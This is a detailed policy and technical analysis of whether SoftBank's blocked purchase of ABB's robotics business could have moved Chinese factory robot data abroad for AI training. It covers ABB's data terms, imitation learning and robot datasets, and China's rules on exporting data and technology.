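ABB has not published how many robots in China use Connected Services or how much data it stores from them, and the worldwide figures are old. ABB (2017) put the number of connected robots at about 7,000, at more than 750 sites in 40 countries. By then it had delivered more than 40,000 robots with built-in connectivity, so fewer than one in five of those were using the service. In Technology Magazine's *Automation beyond imagination* (2021), an ABB manager said that more than 1,000 customers could connect their robots to the cloud ABB had developed with Microsoft. The share of connected robots may have risen a great deal since 2017.

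It is also unclear where the Chinese data is stored. In its general terms for digital services, ABB (2020) states that it serves customers in China from data centres there. ABB (2019) had announced that it would offer "particular" digital products to Chinese customers on Huawei's cloud, but did not specify whether these included the robot services. ABB has not disclosed whether fleet assessment compares robots in China with those elsewhere. If it does, at least some summary data probably crosses the border.

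### What ABB may do with the data

The 2020 terms are the most recent found, and no version specific to robots has been found. A customer's order and any special terms for a service override the 2020 terms, so the rules for a particular factory may differ.

The terms divide data into two categories. "ABB Device Data" is information that ABB's devices or software generate about their own operation, such as diagnostics, and it belongs to ABB. "Your Content" is everything else that ABB measures or the customer provides, and the customer keeps its rights in it. A gearbox alarm is clearly device data and a program the customer wrote is clearly content, but joint positions are harder to classify because they describe both how the arm is working and what the customer is making.

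ABB can use even the customer's content for its own purposes. The terms allow ABB, its affiliates and its subcontractors to collect, store and analyse this content to provide the service, improve existing products and develop new ones, which ABB then owns. ABB does not mention AI in this clause, but the wording is broad enough to include training a model. The confidentiality rules do not prevent this, because they allow any use the contract permits. A customer who wanted to rule out AI training would have to negotiate a separate term.

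Under the terms, customers in China also agree that ABB may send their content out of the country "based on your consent" for the same purposes, including product development. ABB may also ask them to sign further consent forms if the law requires it. It is unclear whether signing the main contract already counts as consent. The export clause covers only the customer's content, so the terms do not require ABB to ask before exporting device data, though Chinese law may restrict exports of both.

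### What a new owner would gain

Buying ABB's robotics business would not have made SoftBank the owner of ABB's customers' data. The robots belong to the factories that bought them. ABB's digital terms give it rights only where a customer has signed up for a service, and it holds data only if that service has collected some. If a car plant had 500 ABB robots and none sent data to ABB, SoftBank would have had no more access to the plant's data than ABB did.

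The EU Data Act similarly separates control of data from ownership of the product. Its "data holder" is whoever has the right and the technical ability to make a connected product's data available, and this need not be the product's owner. IDEALworks' *Pre-Contractual Information* (2025) names IDEALworks as the data holder for its mobile robots, while ABB says that it may be the data holder for its electrical products in some cases. *Data Act and Physical AI*, a guide by the law firm CMS, explains that manufacturers must make a robot's data easily accessible to the user by default. The Act does not give factories in China this right of access, but they face the same practical question of who can access the data.

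SoftBank could have acquired whatever rights to data ABB has, because the terms let ABB transfer a contract to a successor without the customer's consent. The terms also define affiliates as companies linked to the contracting company by control or a stake of at least 50 percent, "presently or in the future". Once the robotics holding company or one of its subsidiaries had taken over the contracts, SoftBank, as the holding company's sole owner, would have counted as an affiliate, and so would the other companies SoftBank controls.

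SoftBank's investment would not have made OpenAI an affiliate, because SoftBank is only a minority shareholder. OpenAI might have gained access under these terms in two other ways. A joint venture in which SoftBank held half the shares would meet the 50 percent test. The robotics company could also have hired OpenAI as a subcontractor, which the terms allow without notice to the customer. In either case, the terms would still have limited how OpenAI could use the data.

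The sale would not in itself have moved any data. Records in a customer's database would have stayed there, and data in a Chinese data centre would have stayed in China until someone decided to export it and met the legal requirements. ABB's parent company in Zürich can already use Chinese customers' content for product development under the same terms, because it counts as an affiliate of ABB's Chinese subsidiary. The sale would have given that right to SoftBank, another foreign company with a much stronger interest in AI.

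ABB has not explained how it is dividing existing customer data between its robotics business and the rest of the group. ABB Robotics Switzerland Limited and the companies it controls already have their own *Privacy Notice*, but it covers only the personal data of people who make privacy requests and has no rules for data from machines.

A new owner could have changed more about the data that robots will produce. The owner of a robot maker decides what its next controllers record, which functions need an internet connection and what terms new customers sign. The 2020 terms also let ABB install software updates remotely, "with or without notice". ABB can change the terms by notifying customers, who have 30 days to end the contract if a change seriously harms their rights. SoftBank could have used these powers to start collecting the complete motion records that ABB's services do not appear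 to need. Customers could have refused by disconnecting their robots, but they would have lost remote monitoring and the other connected services.

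## Whether factory robot data can train AI models

According to *Beijing Reportedly Feared Chinese Robot Data Could End Up Training OpenAI's Models* (Tiarsmith, 2026), the Chinese government was reportedly worried that a new owner could collect complete motion records from ABB's robots and use them to train AI models. Whether factory data can train AI depends mostly on what each recording contains. Robots learn well from recordings that combine camera images, instructions and movements from many different places. A welding robot's ordinary log contains one movement repeated thousands of times, with no images of what the robot was working on.

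### How a robot foundation model learns

A conventional industrial robot carries out its program whatever is in front of it. A robot foundation model is a large model trained on data from many robots and tasks, and is meant to control robots in situations nobody programmed. Most are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and produce movement commands. Developers usually start from a model already trained on text and pictures from the internet, so it can recognise objects such as cups before it is trained to control a robot.

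The standard way to teach it to move is imitation learning. A person performs a task, often by steering the robot, while a computer records demonstration data: what the robot sensed at each moment and what action followed. The developers then adjust the model until it gives the recorded actions a high probability. In the simplest version, they minimise this quantity:

L(θ) = −(1/N) × Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | oᵢ, ℓᵢ; θ)

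Here N is the number of recorded moments, i numbers them from 1 to N, and Σ adds up the results. The observation oᵢ is what the robot sensed at moment i, such as camera images and joint angles, ℓᵢ is the instruction, and aᵢ is the action the demonstrator took. θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, often several billion of them, and p is the probability that the model with those numbers assigns to the recorded action. The logarithm is natural. L, called the loss, is zero if the model assigns every recorded action a probability of 1, and rises as those probabilities fall.

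Suppose a camera shows a red cup on the left and a blue cup on the right. In one demonstration the instruction is "pick up the red cup" and the action is to reach left. In another the picture is the same, the instruction is "pick up the blue cup" and the action is to reach right. An untrained model gives each direction a probability of 0.5:

L = −½ × (log 0.5 + log 0.5) = 0.69

After some training it gives 0.9 to the correct direction for the red cup and 0.8 for the blue one:

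L = −½ × (log 0.9 + log 0.8) = 0.16

If the developers delete the instructions, the model receives the same input for both demonstrations and has to give the same probabilities. The best it can do is assign a probability of 0.5 to each direction, so the loss stays at 0.69 however many copies of the recordings the developers add.

A fixed robot program causes the opposite problem. Suppose the data consist of 1,440 recordings of an arm reaching left for a cup that is always in the same place. A model can bring its training loss to zero by always reaching left, without using the picture. It will then reach left even when the cup is on the right, so it has learned nothing beyond what the original program already did.

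Real models predict more complex movements than left or right. Physical Intelligence, a Californian company, designed its 2024 model π0 to produce 50 steps of movement at once, and trained it to turn random noise into a plausible movement rather than choose one from a list. The training data still consists of observations, instructions and the actions that followed.

Imitation also lets small mistakes compound, which affects which data are useful. A model that makes a small mistake ends up in a position that no demonstrator was ever in, so its next mistake is likely to be larger. Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the total error can grow with the square of a task's length. The usual remedy is to include recordings in which something goes wrong and someone corrects it. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey of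 models for industry, draws the same lesson from recent work on datasets, in which researchers deliberately included failures and recoveries.

### Why robot data is scarce

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons. Robotics has no comparable stock of existing data, which Skild AI's *The Reindustrial Revolution* (2026) calls an "Internet of robot data."

Robot models have far fewer situations to learn from than language models do. Meta trained its Llama 3 language model in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, which is roughly 11 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 85,000 years to read them. Generalist AI, an American robotics startup, announced in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation, or about 31 years. That was far more than other developers had disclosed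 at the time. The comparison is crude, because an hour of video holds much more raw data than an hour of reading.

The most direct source of training data is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task. It records exact actions and matching images, but it is slow. In the DROID project (2024), 50 people at 13 institutions spent twelve months steering robot arms of the same type to produce 76,000 demonstrations, or about 350 hours of data.

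Video of people is cheaper and far more plentiful than robot data. But it doesn't include measurements of movement or force, so developers have to estimate how the hand moved and translate that into movements for a gripper, and they can't see how hard the person pressed. Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that adding human video roughly doubled its model's performance in situations that only the video covered. The video helped only when the model had already learned from a wide variety of robot data.

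Simulation can produce almost any quantity of training data. In 2025, NVIDIA, the American chip company, generated 780,000 simulated demonstrations for its GR00T N1 model in 11 hours, the equivalent of about 6,500 hours of human work. It reported that the model performed 40 percent better when trained on both simulated demonstrations and real recordings than on real recordings alone. Simulated physics is least reliable for tasks that depend heavily on contact, such as bending a cable or pushing a plug into a tight socket.

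The last source is robots already doing useful work. Their data cost little extra, since the job pays for the robot. *Robot-Powered Data Flywheels* (2025) describes robots that use a foundation model to perform tasks while collecting data to improve it. In its main experiment, data from a robot that photographed library shelves improved a model's recognition of text in several languages, but not its control of movement.

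Physical Intelligence came closer to factory work in November 2025 with a model called π*0.6. Its robots made espresso, folded laundry and assembled boxes, and the company trained the model on the robots' successes and failures and on corrections from human operators. On the hardest tasks, the robots completed more than twice as much work in the same time and failed about half as often. They had cameras, a learning model already controlled them, and the developers recorded whether each attempt worked, whereas an arm running a fixed program usually has none of these things.

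### Variety against quantity

ABB's strength is the number of robots it has installed. How useful their data would be for training therefore depends largely on whether a model improves just from more robot data or needs more varied data.

The first large attempt to pool robot data was *Open X-Embodiment* (2023). Researchers at 21 institutions combined 60 existing datasets into one collection of more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot. They trained a fairly small model on part of the collection and tested it in several laboratories. In laboratories with little data of their own, the model succeeded about 50 percent more often than the method each laboratory had developed for its robot, but where a laboratory had plenty of data, the small model did no better than one trained on that laboratory's data alone.

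Tests of a larger model gave clearer evidence that skills can pass between robots. The researchers tested a Google robot on tasks missing from its own training data but present in recordings from another, cheaper arm. The model trained on the pooled data succeeded in 75.8 percent of trials, compared with 27.3 percent for a model trained without it. When the researchers removed the cheaper arm's recordings from the training data, success fell to 42.8 percent.

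Lin, Hu, Sheng and colleagues directly tested the effect of variety in training data in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024). They collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with handheld grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots, separately varying the number of places, objects and demonstrations. Performance in new places kept improving as they added places and objects, but extra demonstrations with the same object in the same place soon stopped helping. Using this result, four people collected enough data in one afternoon for a robot to succeed about 90 percent of the time at two tasks in new places with new objects.

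Physical Intelligence found a similar pattern with a much larger model, π0.5, in 2025. The company wanted a wheeled robot to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in unfamiliar homes, and it had about 400 hours of recordings from such robots in around 100 homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6 percent of the examples came from other sources, including other robots and the internet. With about 100 homes in the training data, the model did about as well in a new home as a version trained on data from that home. When the company left out the data from other robots, performance dropped noticeably.

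Research in China suggests that training data need not come from many types of robot. The robot maker AgiBot and its research partners released AgiBot World in 2025, with more than a million recordings of 217 tasks from about 100 robots of largely the same design. Models first trained on it performed about 30 percent better on average than those first trained on Open X-Embodiment. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025), Shi, Chen and colleagues used AgiBot's data to compare kinds of variety. Adding tasks helped more than adding demonstrations of each task. A model trained on good data from one type of robot adapted well to others. Differences between the human operators, especially in how fast they moved, could make learning harder.

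Quantity still matters once the data are varied. Generalist AI trained its GEN-0 models on its 270,000 hours of data, recorded in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. Models with about a billion adjustable numbers stopped improving with more data, while those with seven billion or more kept improving. The more data the company used in general training, the better the models predicted actions after further training on a specific job. This is the best evidence that robot models may improve with more data and computing power, as language models did. But these results measure errors in predicting the next action, and a robot that predicts most actions well can still drop the part.

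Google DeepMind's recent models show that a robot model may need little data to learn a new job after broad training. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reports that the smaller version of the July 2026 model can adapt to a new type of two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presented the next version on 10 November. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes trials of that version at Mercedes-Benz factories in Hungary and Germany, where humanoid robots picked loose metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into containers with a 96 percent success rate.

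The improvement over earlier models was large on some tasks. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), success rates rose from 0 to 93 percent for closing a toolbox lid, from 29 to 75 percent for taking down a hanging cup and setting it on a table, and from 0 to 52 percent for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

The factory result is impressive but hard to interpret. Jeff Cardenas, head of the company that built the humanoids, told 科创板日报 that performance rose markedly after a few weeks of additional training and fell only slightly when the robots moved to the real production line (*谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, 2026). According to the same article, Google had not disclosed how many trials it ran, how long they lasted or how fast the line moved. If the 96 percent success rate refers to single brackets and a robot handles two a minute, it would fail about once every 12 minutes, too often for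 most car plants. Mercedes-Benz still treats the work as a proof of concept.

### What ABB's records could teach

ABB's robots would produce more data than any dataset above contains. If all of the more than 430,000 robots ABB has installed ran at once, they would produce 270,000 hours of movement in about 38 minutes.

Most factory robot data would be repetition. If 1,000 robots each ran a single one-minute program around the clock for a year, they would log 8.76 million hours, but only 1,000 different minutes of movement, or about 17 hours. Even if each factory changed its programs every month, the total would be only 200 hours. Based on Lin and colleagues' findings, the rest would add almost nothing. Joint logs also contain no pictures or instructions, so a model could learn from those 200 hours how arms move, but not why.

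ABB's records do have one advantage over human video, because their time-stamped positions provide the actions for a training example, which developers have to estimate from video. If a factory also kept synchronised camera images, an engineer who knows what each program is for could add the instructions afterwards.

Some kinds of factory work would produce more useful training data than others. The ratings in this table are inferred from the experiments above, since nobody has published a measurement on ABB's data.

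| Record | What a model could learn from it | What is usually missing | Likely value for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint log of a fixed program | Exact movements | Images, instructions, variation | Very low |
| Camera-guided picking | How to grasp many different objects, and which grasps fail | Written instructions | High |
| Force-controlled assembly | How to correct a movement by touch | Images, variety of parts | Moderate to high |
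| Stoppage and recovery | How to get out of trouble | Images, and anything the operator did by hand | Moderate if complete, otherwise low |
| Robot program | How engineers turn a job into code | Images, forces | Low for movement, higher for writing programs |
| Digital model of a cell | Realistic settings for simulation | Real sensor readings | Moderate |

Camera-guided picking provides the most useful training data because the objects change and the robot has to respond to what it sees. A warehouse robot that picks 600 items an hour makes 600 slightly different decisions, while a welding robot may make none. A sensor in the gripper can also detect whether the robot is holding anything, so each attempt can be labeled a success or failure automatically.

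Some experimental evidence suggests that force data is useful for training. In *ForceVLA* (2025), a Chinese research team gave a vision-language-action model readings from a force sensor and tested it on tasks such as inserting a plug. Its average success rate was about 23 percentage points higher than that of a comparable model without that design. Human video cannot supply force readings and simulators reproduce them poorly, so factories that do force-controlled assembly have data that is hard to get elsewhere. It is not known how much of this data ABB has collected from its customers.

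Records of faults are useful for training only if they include the repair. An alarm log may show that an arm stopped at 10:42 because a part had jammed and restarted at 10:47, but not how a technician opened the cell and pulled the part out by hand, which is what a model needs to learn. If the technician instead steered the arm free with the handheld control unit, the controller could have recorded the recovery, but a model would still need a camera image to identify what had jammed.

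ABB's data could be used in two ways that do not require motion logs. The first is to train a language model on robot programs, which are text, so a model could learn from them as it learns from other code. Relatively little code in ABB's language, RAPID, is public, so backups of customers' programs could help a model write better programs for new jobs. The second is simulation. In March 2026 ABB Robotics announced that it was integrating NVIDIA's Omniverse libraries, which provide realistic graphics and physics, into its RobotStudio design software. A developer with a cell's digital model and program could replay the program in simulation, move the parts around and generate images to match each movement. Gasgoo reports that Google already does something similar, using its Gemini 4 Argon model to build simulated training data from real situations. Both uses depend on files that customers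 regard as their own designs.

There is no known published experiment that trained a robot foundation model on ordinary logs from deployed industrial robots. This is only weak evidence that the logs are useless, because the companies that hold them have little reason to publish what they do with them, and researchers seldom report that a dataset was useless for training. But developers who badly need data have spent heavily on teleoperation and simulation even though hundreds of thousands of factory robots were already in operation, which suggests that they do not expect much from the logs.

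The closest case is Covariant, which former OpenAI researchers founded to make robots pick goods in warehouses. In 2024 it introduced RFM-1, a model trained on years of data from its customers' picking robots and on text and videos from the internet. ABB had partnered with Covariant in 2020 to sell picking robots, so some of the data may well have come from robot arms made by ABB. The robots had cameras and ran Covariant's software, so Covariant collected the data through its software without any change in who owned the robot maker. Amazon later hired Covariant's founders and licensed its models.

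### Skild AI and SoftBank's other robotics companies

Of the companies SoftBank has invested in, Skild AI has the clearest use for ABB's robots. It is developing Skild Brain, a foundation model meant to work on any robot. SoftBank and NVIDIA led a $1.4 billion investment round in early 2026 that valued Skild at more than $14 billion, according to *Skild AI, Nvidia deploy robot brain on Blackwell assembly lines* (Sriram, 2026).

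In March 2026, five months after SoftBank agreed to buy ABB's robotics business, Skild AI and ABB Robotics announced a partnership to build Skild's AI model, Skild Brain, into ABB's robots. Skild made a similar agreement with Universal Robots, which makes small robot arms that work beside people. Collecting data was an explicit aim. Skild's chief executive, Deepak Pathak, told Sriram that working with manufacturers that already have hundreds of thousands of robots in use "establishes the data flywheel," a cycle in which robots collect data, the data improve the model, and the better model allows more robots to be installed. Skild plans to start in factories and use their data to help it expand into hospitals and hotels, and eventually homes.

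In the announcement by Skild AI (2026), ABB's president of robotics, Marc Segura, spoke of helping customers automate faster and handle more complex work, but did not mention data.

Skild has little reason to want ABB's old logs, because it trains mostly on human video and simulation and then adds a small amount of data from the task in question. For a Foxconn factory in Houston that builds racks for NVIDIA's processors, it taught a pair of robot arms to place a metal power bar and a block, drive 16 screws and remove the block. Skild says the small amount of robot data for that job need not come from a real robot. The flywheel depends on future recordings from robots that already run Skild Brain, which would have cameras and respond to what they saw. A robot that ABB installed in 2015 to repeat one weld contributes nothing to the flywheel unless its owner refits it.

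ABB's partnership with Skild is the only arrangement on public record that connects ABB's robots with AI training at a SoftBank-backed company. Neither partner has published terms for the data. It is not known whether Skild may keep what the robots record, whether customers can refuse, where the recordings go, or whether the partnership covers China. ABB entered the partnership while it still owned the robotics business, so the data exchange does not depend on SoftBank completing the purchase.

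The other robotics companies on SoftBank's list have less obvious uses for the data. Berkshire Grey builds warehouse picking systems and could benefit from recordings of camera-guided grasping. AutoStore's robots mostly carry bins along a grid, which has little in common with welding or assembly. Agile Robots makes arms and humanoids and might use force data. However, Parada thanks it as a partner in Gemini Robotics 2, so it also works with one of OpenAI's main competitors. SoftBank did not mention transferring customer data to these companies when it announced the purchase.

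### OpenAI's work on robots

OpenAI wound down its robotics team in 2020, a year after training a robot hand in simulation to solve a Rubik's Cube. Its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba later cited the limited supply of robot data and a faster route to general AI through other methods, according to Shao (2026) in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*. OpenAI returned to robotics in 2024 through a partnership with Figure, a maker of humanoid robots. Figure ended the partnership in February 2025 to develop its own AI.

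By September 2026 OpenAI was preparing to collect data itself. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI重新组建机器人团队 27个招聘岗位揭示全栈硬件战略* (2026), a Chinese commentary on OpenAI's job advertisements, counted 27 robotics positions on 19 September, up from 11 in May. They included gear and motor engineers, and managers for a large, permanently running site where real robots would generate training data. In October *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot* (Parvez, 2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman considered the robot's "brain" harder to build than its body. Altman is aiming for a first public demonstration in 2027.

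On 13 November, nine days after SoftBank received notice of the prohibition, Shao reported that OpenAI had disbanded its robotics team. The researchers moved to the main research group, and the hardware and applied teams moved to product development. OpenAI said the change was meant to speed up its robotics work. At the start of the year its researchers had expected to build on video-generating models such as Sora. They changed their minds when general models, including GPT-6 Astra, proved able to control robots directly. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao that OpenAI probably no longer saw robotics as a special problem.

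If that view is right, all robot data becomes less important to OpenAI, because the model learns most of what it needs from text, code and images. The main evidence against that view is that GPT-6, according to 虎嗅网, did very well at coarse movements but succeeded only 10 percent of the time in a puzzle task that required precise contact and force control. Newer models may already do better. But a company that wanted to improve a model's performance on such tasks would find recordings of force-controlled assembly, with the accompanying camera images, more useful than any other factory data.

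OpenAI could collect such recordings at its own site, where it could choose the sensors and label every attempt. A factory has real parts and mistakes, which a test site can only imitate, but it also has customers who do not want their production methods used to train someone else's model. There is no public record of ABB, SoftBank or any of SoftBank's robotics companies agreeing to give OpenAI data from ABB's robots.

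## China's rules on sending industrial data and technology abroad

ABB's robotics business in China already has to follow rules on sending data and technology abroad, and SoftBank would have had to follow the same rules. They depend mainly on the type of data or technology, so a change of owner doesn't affect whether they apply. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, controls exports of data. The Ministry of Commerce controls exports of technology, meaning knowledge of how to make or do something.

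### Important data

The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, sorts data by the harm that a leak or misuse could cause. Most business records are general data. Important data could harm national security or the public interest if leaked or misused. Core data is a higher, much narrower category that concerns national security and the foundations of the economy.

Under the State Council's regulations on network data, in force since January 2025, data can also count as important if it reaches a certain precision or scale. This matters for a robot maker because operating hours collected from every connected ABB robot in China could reveal trends in whole industries.

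A company must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before it exports important data. For several years this rule caused trouble because few companies had been told which of their data was important. In March 2024 the CAC eased the rule, so a company now has to apply only if an authority has notified it that its data is important or has published a list that includes the data. The same provisions exempt data from international trade and cross-border manufacturing, as long as it contains no important data or personal information. Free-trade zones, including Shanghai's, may publish their own lists of data that needs approval, and companies there can export other data without it.

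The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has had its own data rules since January 2023. They cover data from design, production, management and maintenance, which includes practically everything a factory robot records. Companies must sort their data and report any important data to the local industry regulator, which has 20 working days to review the entry. The criteria for important data are broad, and include a threat to AI or another field tied to national security, and serious damage to an industry's technical progress. An official could cite these criteria to classify a large collection of robot recordings as important.

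The sorting is far from finished. In 2024 the ministry set a target of having data classified at 45,000 industrial companies by the end of 2026. China has roughly half a million larger industrial companies.

China does not appear to have published a list of important data specific to robots. Its rules for cars show what one might look like. Under rules from 2021, video of a car's surroundings is important data if it includes faces or number plates. In June 2025, the industry ministry and other authorities published draft guidance on exporting car data, which also covers design and manufacturing data. The ministry set up a standards committee on humanoids and embodied AI (AI that controls a physical body) in late 2025. Technical standards can set how companies format and label robot recordings, but not who may export them.

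### A worked case: robot images from Shanghai

Suppose a factory in Shanghai makes car seats. One of its ABB robots uses a camera to pick metal brackets out of a bin, and the robot has started dropping them. The factory stores the camera images on its own server and wants ABB engineers in Sweden to look at them over a remote connection.

The CAC's filing guidance counts data stored in China as exported if people or organisations abroad can search, retrieve or download it. This applies even if engineers abroad save no copy and work for the same group as the Chinese company that runs the server. To avoid an export, a company that stores data in China therefore also has to block access from abroad.

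The images are probably not important data, because brackets for car seats are ordinary goods. If no authority has notified the factory or published a list that covers such images, the factory needs no assessment. If the robot handled parts for military aircraft, the images could well be important data, or state secrets under a separate law.

If workers appear in the pictures, the factory is also exporting personal information. It can usually skip the CAC's export procedures if it sends ordinary personal information on fewer than 100,000 people a year, but the limits are stricter for sensitive information such as facial recognition data. The easiest way to avoid exporting personal information is to aim the camera only at the bin.

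If the images did count as important data, the "data processor", the organisation that decides why and how to use them, would have to submit the application. For a repair, that is the factory. But if ABB wanted to keep the images to improve its own gripping software, it would be deciding the purpose and would probably have to apply for that use itself. ABB might also hold images from hundreds of factories, and the whole collection could count as important data even if no single factory's images did.

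The applicant first assesses the risks itself and agrees a contract with the foreign recipient. It then files through the provincial office, in this case Shanghai's:

| Step | Normal time limit |
|---|---|
| Provincial office checks that the application is complete | 5 working days |
| CAC decides whether to accept it | 7 working days |
| CAC assesses the export | 45 working days, which it can extend |

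That makes 57 working days, or nearly three months, which is too long for a factory that needs a robot repaired immediately. But an approval lasts three years, so a company can get one for remote support before anything breaks. An applicant who disagrees with the result has 15 working days to request a second assessment, which is final.

Companies have a reasonable chance of approval. The CAC reported in April 2025 that it had completed 44 assessments involving important data and rejected 7 of them (16 percent). The applications covered 509 items of data, and the CAC allowed 325 of them (64 percent) to leave the country. These figures exclude companies that never applied because they expected a refusal.

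If the factory let the engineers view important data without approval, the authorities could order it to stop and fine it between 100,000 and 1 million yuan. In serious cases the fine can reach 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, and the authorities can suspend the business or revoke its licences. They can also fine the managers responsible.

### Technology exports

An image of a robot at work is data, while the knowledge of how to build that robot or run a difficult manufacturing process is technology. One file can be both. If a factory sent a foreign plant its complete settings for a secret welding process, it would be exporting data and transferring technology, and would have to check both sets of rules.

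The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology keep a catalogue of controlled technologies. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), an English translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, lists technologies that nobody may export and a much larger number whose export is restricted. Under separate regulations, the exporter of a restricted technology first applies to the provincial commerce department, which has 30 working days to decide whether the parties may begin substantive negotiations. Once the parties have signed a contract, the exporter applies for the licence. Technologies outside the catalogue don't need a licence, but the parties have to register the contract.

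China has used the catalogue to influence a company sale before. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the two ministries added technology for personalised recommendations to the restricted list. After that, a sale that included TikTok's recommendation algorithm needed a Chinese licence, and Beijing did not need to review the buyer.

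The ministries proposed the next revision on 16 October 2026, less than three weeks before SoftBank received notice of the prohibition. The official notice, 商务部 (2026), lists 40 technologies: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. China's Ministry of Commerce said the revision would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict exports of 26. The prohibited technologies include AI that generates malicious code, and the restricted ones include AI-assisted searching for software vulnerabilities. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft also covers design technology for AI chips with stacked components.

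Neither the notice nor the ministry's explanation mentions robots. The notice groups the AI technologies under large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. A robot foundation model could conceivably count as a large model, but an ordinary robot controller doesn't resemble anything in these categories.

The draft item closest to the reported worry about ABB concerns training data. It would prohibit exports of large models that provide services after training on China's core data, the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports in *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). Pictures of brackets in a bin would fall far short of qualifying as core data. The item also wouldn't cover a model that OpenAI trained in the United States on recordings from Chinese factories, because that model would never have been in China. Only the rules on data exports could have stopped the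 recordings from reaching it.

The ministry's test for AI is whether restricted technology leaves China. A company would need a licence to install a restricted model on a server abroad, though the procedure would be quicker for lower-risk cases such as its own overseas cloud. It would not need a licence to let foreign customers use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The ministry also exempts products made with a controlled technology, and small versions of a restricted model that run on a local device. A Chinese robot maker could therefore probably export a robot with a compact model, even if the full model needed a licence.

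The differences are easier to see with examples. The last column assumes that the draft takes effect as the ministry has described it.

| Action | Data export rules | Technology export rules |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers abroad view images from a Shanghai robot | Export; assessment needed for important data | Normally none, unless the images convey a controlled process |
| A Chinese plant sends its process settings to a foreign plant | Export; assessment needed for important data | Licence needed if the process is restricted |
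| A developer trains a restricted model in China and installs it abroad | The training data can stay in China | Licence needed |
| Foreign customers use that model online | The training data can stay in China | Outside the controls |
| A Chinese factory ships a finished robot abroad | Only if it contains stored data | Outside the controls as a product |

One requirement in the October notice took effect immediately. Until the final catalogue is in force, anyone exporting a technology on the draft list must register first, and this includes exports already under way. The requirement applies to sales and licences, and also when a foreign party becomes the owner or actual controller of a technology in China, so buying a company can count even if no files are sent abroad. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), expected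 the requirement to affect cross-border investments and corporate deals, especially in biopharma.

The duty probably had little effect on SoftBank. It would apply only if ABB's Chinese robotics business owned one of the 40 technologies, and there is no public sign that it does. The wording also fits a transfer from a Chinese owner to a foreign one, and it is unclear whether it covers a transfer from a Swiss owner, ABB, to a Japanese one, SoftBank.

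Registering is much easier than obtaining a licence. The exporter gives the names of the parties, the destination, the technology, its use and the expected price. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the AI developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October, six days after the notice, so that they could release models openly and license them abroad.

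Public comments on the draft closed on 15 November. No final version is known to have appeared since, so the registration duty still applies.

### Whether these rules made a prohibition unnecessary

If Chinese officials were worried about robotics data leaving the country, they could have let SoftBank buy the business and enforced the data rules. China restricted Tesla's data while letting the company keep full ownership of its Shanghai car factory. Tesla's cars film Chinese roads, and in 2021 it opened a data centre in China to store the recordings. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors in January 2025 that China did not allow Tesla to transfer training video out of the country, and that the US government did not allow it to train its AI in China. Tesla instead used videos of Chinese roads that it found on the internet.

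But unlike car video, robotics data is not on a published list of important data. Since China eased its rules in 2024, a robot maker can send most motion records and many camera images abroad without asking for permission, so the existing rules leave out much of the data that reportedly caused the concern. This is the biggest weakness in the argument that a prohibition was unnecessary.

The authorities could fix this weakness by having the industry ministry publish a list that classifies large collections of robot recordings as important data. The export assessment would then apply to every robot maker in China. That would also burden Chinese robot makers that want to service machines they have sold abroad or train models with foreign partners, whereas a prohibition burdens only one buyer.

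The rules are also hard to enforce because they rely on companies to classify their own data honestly. A robot's joint records use so little bandwidth that they could be sent through an encrypted maintenance connection without anyone noticing the extra traffic. Regulators often learn of an export only after something else has gone wrong. In September 2025, for example, Chinese police announced a penalty against Dior's Shanghai company, which had sent customers' personal data to France without following any of the required procedures. The case came to light after a data leak in May.

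A late discovery is worse for training data than for most other data, because deleting recordings does not remove what a model has already learned from them. The maximum fine of 10 million yuan is about 0.03 percent of the $5.375 billion purchase price. The power to suspend a business is a much stronger deterrent to a company that earns around 30 percent of its revenue in China.

Besides data, an owner could take abroad what its engineers know. An engineer who has spent ten years setting up robots in Chinese battery plants knows which grippers fail and how hard to press a cell into its frame, and she can explain this to colleagues in another country. China's technology rules cover technical services and transfers of know-how, but customs officers cannot inspect conversations, and most of this knowledge is not on any restricted list.

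All three gaps also exist under ABB's ownership, so blocking the sale leaves them open. It only stops the business from passing to an owner with more reason to use them.

### Conditions instead of a prohibition

The review office could have approved the purchase with conditions, instead of forbidding it or relying on the data rules alone. The threat of having to sell the Chinese business after a breach would deter SoftBank far more than a fine of 10 million yuan. Conditions can also cover data that no authority has classified as important.

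The most obvious condition is local storage, which would require ABB's Chinese subsidiary to keep all customer data on servers in China. As the case of the Shanghai images shows, this achieves little if engineers in Sweden can still open the files, so the office would also have to limit remote access.

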